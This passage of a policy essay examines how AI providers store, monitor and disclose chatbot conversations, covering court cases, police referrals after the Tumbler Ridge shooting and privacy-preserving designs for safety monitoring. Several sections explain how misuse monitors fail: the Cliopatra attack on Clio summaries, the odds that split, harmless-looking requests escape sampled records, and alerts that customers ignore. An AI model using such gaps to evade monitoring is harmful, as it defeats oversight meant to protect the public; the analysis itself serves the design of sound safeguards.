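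Whether police need a warrant to open a reported file can depend on whether a company employee looked at it first. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, because the investigator learned more from the images than Google had. Other appeals courts have disagreed, reasoning that a match with a known image already reveals what the file contains.

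Human review protects people from mistaken flags, but under the Ninth Circuit's rule it also widens what police can see without a warrant. The case for requiring a warrant should be stronger when only a classifier has scanned a chat, because a malware or violence score is much less certain than a match with a known photograph.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. She also injured about 25 people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

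OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether to ban it and whether to call the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", then the company's threshold for a referral. The posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Lethbridge Herald (2026). According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts and some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it.

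When the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognizing banned users who come back had missed her.

The monitoring largely worked in this case, though people often cite it as an argument for more monitoring. The classifier flagged the account, people read the conversations, and OpenAI still knew about them eight months later, so keeping everyone's chats for longer would have added nothing. OpenAI needed a better way to link the two accounts and, if its critics are right, a lower threshold for calling the police.

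It is less clear what a call would have achieved. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home, and doctors had hospitalized her involuntarily more than once. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by CIGI, a Canadian research institute, reports that police had also seized guns from the household, then returned them after the lawful owner petitioned for them. A referral in June might have made police look at the guns again, or they might have added it to her file without acting.

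In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the people who write similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 20,000 equally alarming accounts in a year, and ten of the users go on to attack someone. To catch all ten, OpenAI would have to report all 20,000 users, and police would visit 2,000 homes for each attacker. The real numbers are unknown. Some visits would help a person in crisis, but OpenAI has pointed out that officers arriving unannounced can distress a young person, and a visit to someone who is ill and armed can do much more harm.

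### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before O'Leary wrote. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time before referring a user, because people planning violence may not discuss all three with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the June account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

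No law had set a fine for failing to report, and JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) described it as uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report. Lawsuits and public anger can still push a company to report, as a fine would. In Takáts's crying-wolf model, a bank reports more when it expects to lose more by staying silent. OpenAI could now lose an enormous amount by missing a killer, but very little by making a mistaken referral in good faith. AI companies may therefore begin to over-report before any legislature requires reports.

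Canada's proposal so far is milder than a duty to report users to police. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require operators of public chatbots to tell a new Digital Safety Commission how they decide whether to notify police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. They would also have to disclose how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. Operators would have to disclose their criteria "if any", so a company could lawfully have none. If a user expressed an intention to kill, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

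Bill C-34 would not require operators to search for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. The commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Companies may treat that guidance as binding.

*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in the Epoch Times, argues that the bill's unclear duties and heavy penalties will push companies to monitor conversations more closely and pass more of them to police. The bill doesn't punish a company for failing to notify, so any such pressure would be indirect. For example, a company that has to publish its criteria may not want to look lax next to its competitors. The crisis rule does require software to read every message for signs of violent intent, but that software can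 work during the chat and needs no stored record.

Publishing the number of notifications would be useful, since outsiders now have little idea how often AI companies call the police. But the bill doesn't require publishing how many notifications turned out to be justified, and outsiders can't tell from the count alone whether a company is being careful or acting out of fear.

As of December 5, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general wants to go further and asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the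 University of Calgary, doubted soon after the attack that a legal standard for reporting would differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. She may be right, because a legislature that wants to spare thousands of harmless people a police visit will also end up with a standard like "credible and imminent".

The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

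### When police ask for records

Police can also ask the provider for records. In the US, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's name, payment details and connection times. Since the *Warshak* ruling on email, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant before handing over the text of messages. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe the records contain evidence of a crime.

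Most warrants for user data start with a known suspect, but one that Forbes reported on in October 2025 started with the text of two prompts. Forbes called it the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data. An undercover agent had been talking to the administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared the prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them, although agents eventually identified the suspect from other details he had revealed.

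Few people will object to that particular search, but the same method could find everyone who asked about a protest or an abortion drug. Searching for whoever typed a given sentence only works if the provider has everyone's conversations to search. Deleting logs after thirty days would limit such a search to the past month.

According to Forbes, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and handed over information on 132 accounts. In the same six months, it disclosed far more material through its own reports, which covered about 31,500 pieces of suspected child abuse content. Both numbers are old, and ChatGPT has grown a great deal since. Government requests for chatbot data could rise toward the level at Google, which gets hundreds of thousands a year across its services and whose email and search records police have used for two decades.

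Officials have already used chats as evidence. Images generated on ChatGPT helped them connect a suspect to the 2025 Pacific Palisades wildfire in California, according to the law firm WSHB. Police often find such material on the suspect's own phone or computer, where a provider's deletion policy has no effect.

### The New York Times case

A court can obtain conversations without the involvement of the police or a suspect. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

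In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by WSHB. The order covered chats that consumers had deleted and temporary chats, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It applied to new chats until September 26, 2025. By then, OpenAI held such chats going back about 166 days instead of the usual 30. If a user deleted a conversation about a divorce that June, OpenAI kept it, even though the user had done nothing to attract attention.

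The next dispute was over handing logs to the publishers, who first asked for 120 million chats and settled for 20 million, according to Sizov's *OpenAI Hid Evidence in ChatGPT Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI drew these at random from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It then proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

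Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The sample of 20 million logs was at most about 0.2 percent of what OpenAI holds, since Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the total at tens of billions. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

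OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing over the first sample. That protects most people well enough, but even without a name, a neighbor could easily recognize someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job at the only hospital there.

Removing more detail from chats makes them worse evidence. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Sizov adds that the sample arrived with so many redactions that the court called it unusable, and that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymized chats for its own use. Much of this is one side's accusation, but it shows why a company facing lawsuits can't treat deleting chats simply as a courtesy to its users, since an opponent may call it destruction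 of evidence.

None of this affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR). That is the best practical argument for not storing conversations, because a court can suspend a retention policy but can't order anyone to produce a record that doesn't exist.

### Claude and the lawyer's secret

US prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude, without instruction from his lawyers, to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, in part because he had later shared them with counsel.

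In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) disagreed. He wrote that Claude isn't a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim. Heppner also couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Even information that Heppner had received from his lawyers lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

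The agents took the documents from Heppner's house, and Anthropic supplied nothing, so immediate deletion by the provider would not have helped him. But part of Rakoff's reasoning depends on what the provider does with chats. A law firm whose contract forbids storage and training could answer his point about confidentiality much better than a consumer can. Rakoff also suggested that Claude might have counted as something like the lawyer's agent if counsel had told Heppner to use it.

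On the same day, another federal court reached a seemingly opposite result, according to *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* (Schwinger, 2026). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court held that a plaintiff representing herself had not given up protection for her case preparation by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons". Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that she would have lost this protection by disclosing the material to an adversary, and that telling a chatbot something is not such a disclosure. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Michigan case concerned work product, a doctrine that protects preparation for a lawsuit. That protection survives many disclosures to third parties, while attorney-client privilege usually doesn't.

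### Whether the Constitution protects chats

How the Fourth Amendment applies to chatbot conversations depends largely on whether the chatbot is treated as a tool or the company behind it as a recipient. Typing into a tool is like writing in a private notebook that someone else stores, while typing to a recipient is like sending the company a letter, which it may show to anyone.

Under *Miller*, a bank customer could not expect privacy in records he had voluntarily shared with his bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone-location data. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that police could use such records to retrace a person's past movements, limited only by how long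 phone companies chose to keep them, which was then up to five years.

Under that reasoning, how long a company keeps chats matters to the constitutional argument. Police may learn about a user's marriage, illness and change of religion from two years of chats, but only about a question from a two-day log. The Court held that obtaining seven days of location data required a warrant, and did not decide whether a shorter period would too.

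Two judges have recently treated chats more like the checks in *Miller*. Rakoff quoted Stein's January order in the OpenAI case, which found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to the platform and that it keeps in the normal course of business. But neither judge was deciding a Fourth Amendment claim, since Stein's order concerned evidence in a civil lawsuit and Rakoff's concerned privilege. Their reasoning would also apply to emails, which people disclose to Google just as voluntarily, yet *Warshak* protected emails.

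The government's best reply is that an email company only carries a message to somebody else, while an AI company answers it. The distinction is fair, but I don't expect it to persuade many judges once they consider how people use these products. No employee of OpenAI writes the reply, and normally none reads the question. A chat is closer to an email than to a deposit slip, so *Carpenter* and *Warshak* together make a good case for requiring a warrant for its text. The case is weaker for metadata such as login times.

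Even a complete victory on this point would protect users less than it seems. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it wouldn't have stopped the publishers from getting 20 million chats or OpenAI from volunteering one to the police. An officer with probable cause would also still get a warrant.

### Europe's limits on purpose and storage

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how the company itself may use and store personal data. The company must collect the data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). It may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require (storage limitation). A provider that logs chats to detect misuse therefore can't simply give the same logs to its advertising department. It should also be able to explain why it needs to keep them for 30 days instead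 of ten, but AI providers have published very little that would explain this.

These rules have large exceptions. EU countries can pass laws that override them to prevent or prosecute crime, as long as the laws are necessary and proportionate. Companies can also keep data they need for legal claims.

Under the GDPR, a US court order to transfer personal data is generally enforceable in Europe only if an international agreement supports it. A US company with European users can therefore face a US order to preserve chats that the GDPR requires it to erase. The company can avoid this conflict entirely only by storing less.

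### Thieves, bugs and insiders

Chat logs have leaked in several ways, few of which involved anyone breaking into a provider's safety records.

In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chats. Later that year, Google's search results included conversations that chatbot users had shared through a link, though many of these users probably thought they were sending it to one friend. Thousands of the conversations came from ChatGPT, and Forbes counted more than 370,000 from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

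The provider's retention of chats mattered most in the DeepSeek case. In another case, reported by Koi Security in December 2025, browser extensions with about eight million users had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots from the screen. Retention hardly mattered there, because the extensions would have copied a company's chats even if it had a ZDR contract.

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. This is modestly reassuring about how Anthropic separates its systems. It is also a warning, because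 an intelligence service would have more time than this friendly startup took and would keep its access secret.

A breach may expose information that the user never saw in the conversation. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* that a chatbot with a memory pulls facts from past conversations into new ones behind the scenes, and that logs may include these hidden steps. A stolen chat about a recipe might then reveal that the user has diabetes. He adds that information spread through such a system is hard to delete.

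Hackers can get customer data without breaking in by posing as police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. A company that has just promised to respond to police faster, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, has to check that the requests come from police.

Employees are also a risk. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors said a colleague had looked up thousands of accounts for the Saudis, including those of dissidents. No comparable case at an AI company has become public. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The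 allegation is unproven, but if it is true, more people could leak or sell users' conversations.

### How the uses of bank reports spread

People who oppose storing conversations often argue that someone will eventually use whatever a company stores. More than fifty years of evidence from banking mostly supports this argument.

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it added intelligence work against international terrorism to the Act's stated purposes. Bank reports can also lead investigators to conduct they weren't looking for. In 2007, banks' reports of odd transfers by New York's governor, Eliot Spitzer, made federal agents suspect corruption, but the money was going to a prostitution ring. Spitzer resigned in March 2008, when the story became public, and prosecutors never charged him.

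The reports grew out of Congress's worry in 1970 about secret foreign accounts, but more recently they have become part of border policy. In March 2025, FinCEN tried to find cartel money by ordering check cashers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Some businesses won court orders against the rule, and FinCEN later raised the threshold to $1,000. In November 2025, it urged money transfer companies to look out for suspicious transfers by immigrants in the country illegally, which could include wages sent home to their families.

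Each step had a legal basis, which makes the precedent awkward for anyone who relies on legal limits. Officials or Congress widened the use of the reports by changing the rules, when the reports and the habit of filing them already existed.

Secrecy rules have also sometimes failed. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs) describing about $2 trillion in transactions. A senior FinCEN adviser who had given SARs to a reporter was later sentenced to six months in prison. The stories had public value because they showed that large banks kept moving money they had themselves called suspicious. But SARs record suspicion rather than guilt, and the people named in them had no chance to reply before the leak.

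### Whether legal limits can hold

The leaked reports were less than 0.02 percent of the more than 12 million SARs that banks and other businesses filed from 2011 to 2017. Tens of thousands of officials have had access to these files, but leaks on this scale have been very rare. Criminal penalties for disclosure seem to deter people fairly well from gossiping about the reports, selling them or publishing them.

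Limits on official use have a worse record, because the officials they restrain can ask for an exception. For example, US law required the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but in 1942 Congress suspended that requirement for the rest of the war. Historians later found that the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. Congress restored the protection after the war, and it has largely held since.

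Courts can also be reluctant to exclude useful evidence. Irish police used stored phone records to help convict an architect, Graham Dwyer, of a murder committed in 2012. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dwyer's case that countries may not store everyone's traffic and location data to fight serious crime. The ruling limited what Ireland could collect in the future, but Ireland's Supreme Court still allowed the records as evidence and upheld his conviction in 2024.

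So the claim that stored data will be used is too strong for any one conversation, but much better as a prediction about a whole archive. The two orders in the New York Times case covered 108 million logs, at most about 1 percent of what OpenAI holds, and nearly all chats will expire without anyone outside the company asking for them. Yet within about a year, newspapers, federal agents and a provincial government had all taken an interest in OpenAI's logs, for reasons unrelated to the company's purpose in keeping them.

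De Mello Barreto's proposed law would bar police from using monitoring data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm. The cases above suggest how to strengthen such a ban. Dwyer's conviction survived because judges could admit the records anyway, so the law would have to make the data inadmissible for other crimes and leave judges no discretion. It would also have to bind civil courts, or another publisher with a copyright claim could still get the logs. Congress could repeal these protections in an emergency, as it did in 1942, but a short retention period would limit how much data was exposed.

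## Restricting who can read stored conversations

A short retention period limits how many conversations a court or a thief can get at once, but someone can still read the ones on file. AI companies have tried several ways to let fewer people read them while keeping a record that software can search. The simplest restricts which employees can open a conversation. The most protective puts the text in storage the customer controls and sends the provider only an alert. The less the provider can read, the harder it is for its staff to investigate a suspicious customer.

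### Human review under tight controls

Anthropic uses the simplest design for the conversations it stores under its 30-day rule. Only a few approved reviewers can open a conversation, and they can't alter the log that records each access. Eligible organizations can also add their own encryption keys and audit logs of access to their data.

A common way to protect such a log is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, reduces any text to a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint of each log entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

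*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

If a reviewer deletes the log entry showing that they opened a law firm's chat, the later fingerprints no longer match. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company needs to regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor.

An access log does little good unless someone checks it. In 2008, UCLA Medical Center moved to fire at least 13 employees for looking at Britney Spears's medical records without a good reason. The hospital could identify them only after they had read the records. Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied 444 employees of another large hospital who had opened patients' records without authorization. The hospital emailed a warning to about half of them. Of those warned, 2 percent did it again, compared with 40 percent of the others. An access log therefore seems to deter people much better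 when they quickly learn that someone is reading it.

A small team also can't review every flagged conversation. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a month and flags 0.05 percent of them, the rate at which Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged traffic. At five minutes each, reviewing the 50,000 flagged conversations would take 26 full-time reviewers. The provider can hire more reviewers, which increases the number of people who might leak a conversation, or let software dismiss most of the flags.

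Some people who read stored conversations may work for another company. OpenAI's list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data, describes a review platform that receives only flagged content and keeps samples during the review.

Controlled review handles difficult cases best, because the reviewer can see, for example, whether someone who asked about a virus also described a plan for a vaccine. But it protects conversations only from the provider's staff. If the provider can decrypt a conversation for a reviewer, a court can order the provider to decrypt it for a newspaper's lawyers.

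### Summaries in place of transcripts

Safety teams often want to know what kinds of misuse are spreading, and they can learn this without reading anyone's conversation. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool called Clio that does this. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations using embeddings. A model then describes each group, under instructions to leave out personal details. Clio drops groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that several hundred people asked about eviction notices, but not who they were.

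Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules. It also helped reveal false positives, such as people's requests for help with their own résumés.

But a summary wasn't enough to act on the spam network, because Anthropic had to find out which accounts belonged to it. Anthropic ran Clio separately for safety investigations and restricted the results to authorized staff, so the privacy of users in those investigations again depended on access controls. It also excluded trusted organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), whose traffic the 30-day rule later covered.

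The summaries can also reveal private information. In 2026, researchers tested Clio's design with an attack called Cliopatra. They planted invented chats similar enough to a target's chat to be grouped with it, so that the group's summary would reveal details about the target. Knowing only a person's basic demographics and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in 39 percent of cases. The model meant to catch private information did not do so reliably. The patients were fictional, and a real attacker would also need to see the summaries, which usually stay inside the company. Still, the attack is a good reason not to share such summaries as freely as anonymous statistics.

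Google researchers proposed a stronger version, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and selects keywords. A model then writes the summaries from those keywords, without access to the conversations.

In its basic form, differential privacy requires that for any two sets of conversations *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible reports *S*,

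P(report from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(report from *D*′ is in *S*)

A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 1, *e*^ε is about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the nurse had asked about her drinking could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 percent after reading the report.

The same guarantee also protects hackers. Suppose software uses these reports to decide whether a particular account is malicious, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent accounts. With ε at 1, it can catch at most 0.27 percent of malicious ones. The limit is much looser for groups, because the exponent for *k* accounts is *k*ε, so a report could still reveal a propaganda operation with 29 accounts, like the one in Bangladesh. Private summaries can help a provider discover new kinds of widespread misuse, but stopping an individual requires a method that reveals more.

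### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores the transcripts it keeps with the customer. When a customer with zero data retention uses it, OpenAI's classifiers check each request as before, and most requests leave no record. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. These details come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide.

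OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy of the record. If the firm has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record. Automated systems can still examine related records together. When they find a risk, the firm receives the full alert and OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, according to a diagram in OpenAI's August preview.

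Under "zero" retention, the firm's own account therefore now holds up to 30 days of encrypted conversations. If a court couldn't get them from OpenAI, it might order the firm to produce them, although the firm could argue for its clients' privilege itself.

Since the system doesn't record everything, it can also miss an attack made up of harmless-looking requests. Suppose no classifier refers any of an attacker's *n* requests, and the sampling policy selects each with probability *s*. The chance that at least two are on file is

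1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ − *ns*(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Requests in the attack | 1% sampled | 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These sampling rates are illustrative. A busy AI agent will leave plenty of evidence at either rate, but a careful person who asks ten questions probably won't. OpenAI could improve its odds of having evidence of misuse by sampling more conversations from new customers or customers with earlier alerts.

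OpenAI has two sets of terms for customers when it withdraws their zero data retention (ZDR) on particular models. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, it stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody reads them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, its staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag.

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only to deal with severe risks, but it states no such condition for Private Retention, so it could impose Private Retention on a customer who has done nothing suspicious. Both sets of terms cover only three of the API's endpoints, including the two main ones for text. They exclude image generation and embeddings, which ordinary ZDR can cover.

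A court could also order OpenAI to hand over text stored under Private Retention. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option for storage on its own servers with keys that only the customer would control. Under that option, OpenAI could hand over the files but could not make them readable without the customer's help.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative to its 30-day rule lets customers store conversations in their own cloud account, encrypt them with their own keys, and have them reviewed by software with no Anthropic employee involved. Anthropic said in its September announcement that customers could turn on each control separately. The software analyzes a "rolling window" of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials.

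This seems to store more than OpenAI's system does, because the customer keeps its inputs and outputs in general, not only those that a classifier or sampling policy selects. The software therefore has a better chance of connecting ten questions that each look harmless, but a break-in to the customer's storage would also expose more.

When the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, security teams can retrieve the case from their storage or through an API and feed it into the software they already use for other security alerts. They can then look up the conversations. Staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners can't read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them for training, even to improve its classifiers.

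Pogorelec illustrates the need for the system with an operation from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent targeted about 50 organizations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check on single requests could miss such an attack. But the new safeguards would help only if the hackers were working through an eligible customer's account, for example with a stolen key.

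### What customers can use in December 2026

OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. The system works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

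| Design | Where the text is | What the provider's staff can see after a flag | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The conversation, if they are approved reviewers | In force since June 9 |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI | The flagged conversation | OpenAI can impose it to address severe risks |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Category and severity, unless the law requires more | OpenAI can impose it after written notice |
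| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Category and severity | Phased rollout since September 22 |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | No text | Public beta since November |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that eligible Anthropic customers on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, have zero data retention through December 31. Amazon will then keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. A bank that wants those records in its own storage has less than four weeks to arrange it. Letting Amazon hold them may be tolerable for a bank that already keeps its files there, since Amazon does not share the conversations with the company that made the model.

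### How software reads what its operator cannot

A classifier can't normally read encrypted text, so the monitoring software has to decrypt each record first. In a typical design, the system encrypts every record with its own key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in the customer's account at a cloud company. To read a record, the software sends the cloud company a request to decrypt the record's key. The cloud company checks that the software has permission and logs the request. The software then decrypts the text in memory, analyzes it and discards the decrypted copy.

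The provider's software can therefore still use "customer-managed" keys. The provider's employees have no copy of the master key, but the software has the customer's permission to use it. If the customer withdraws that permission, the monitoring stops, and the provider has to decide whether to keep serving a customer it can't monitor.

The key log gives customers a limited check. Anthropic says the cloud company's audit logs record every operation it performs with a customer's key. If the software normally unlocks 1,000 records a day and suddenly unlocks 50,000, the customer can ask why. But the log doesn't record what happens to the text afterwards, so the entry would look the same if the software had also sent a copy to an employee's laptop.

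Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's preview. He considers the design feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS. Software updates make verification harder, because a new version may handle the text differently from the one the customer's auditors approved. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, listed updates among the unsolved challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom the system has to trust. Trusted execution environments, which can prove to an outsider what software they are running, would solve part of the verification problem.

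Moving the records also doesn't hide a conversation while the model is responding, because the prompt reaches the provider's computers in a form the model can read.

### When the customer ignores the alert

A security team may be less happy to receive an alert about the company's best engineer or chief executive than one about a thief. In a startup with three employees, the alert may go to the person who triggered it.

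Resellers have an even more direct conflict of interest. If a platform like the one behind the chikungunya grant application received the Safety Cases, it would decide whether to report its own paying users. For now, eligible customers' temporary ZDR on Amazon's cloud is for internal use only, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of an Amazon announcement. This should exclude most resellers. But Anthropic is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, so it will have to decide who receives alerts about those products' users.

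Honest companies also have reasons to dismiss alerts. Confirming misuse creates a document that an opponent could use in court, and the company may have to tell its clients. Dismissing an alert takes a minute. If only 1 percent of alerts are correct, a team that dismisses them all unread will be right 99 percent of the time, so its managers may never notice that nobody is reading them.

Banks face the same temptation when they review alerts about profitable customers, but outsiders check their work. Bank Secrecy Act rules require independent testing of a bank's monitoring program, and government examiners can ask why the bank closed an alert. TD Bank's case shows why outside supervision matters, and also that it can be slow. The bank's automated monitoring had gaps, and prosecutors said that a money launderer had given its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The failures went on for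 years before the case ended in large fines and an independent monitor inside the bank.

A manufacturer that ignores its Safety Cases faces no such examiner. AI providers could fill some of the gap without reading confidential text:

- They could send harmless test alerts and see whether anyone responds.
- They could require customers to report the outcome of severe cases within a fixed time.
- They could make customers let an outside auditor read a sample of closed cases on the customer's own premises.

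The auditor would be the most useful of these, because a dishonest company can answer a test alert promptly and still lie about a real one. For banks, the examiners who already inspect money laundering controls could do this job.

One advantage of OpenAI's design is that OpenAI can notice a customer with repeated severe alerts even if the customer does nothing about them. Anthropic's announcement describes sending flags to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. Under ZDR, Anthropic does keep its classifiers' results on individual requests, so a company that openly asks for malware would still attract attention, but one that splits the work into innocent-looking pieces might not.

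### Patterns across several customers

When customers store their own conversations, it weakens the provider's main advantage, its view of every customer's traffic. Suppose hackers control forty stolen accounts at six companies. If they spread the accounts as evenly as possible, only 114 of the 780 possible pairs, or 15 percent, are within the same company. Software that examines each company separately can't connect the accounts in the other 85 percent.

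The provider's software could compare records across customers, because it can decrypt all of them. Neither company said in announcing its system whether it would do so. Customers may object even if no person reads anything. An alert telling one bank that an attack matches activity at another company could reveal that the other company has had a break-in.

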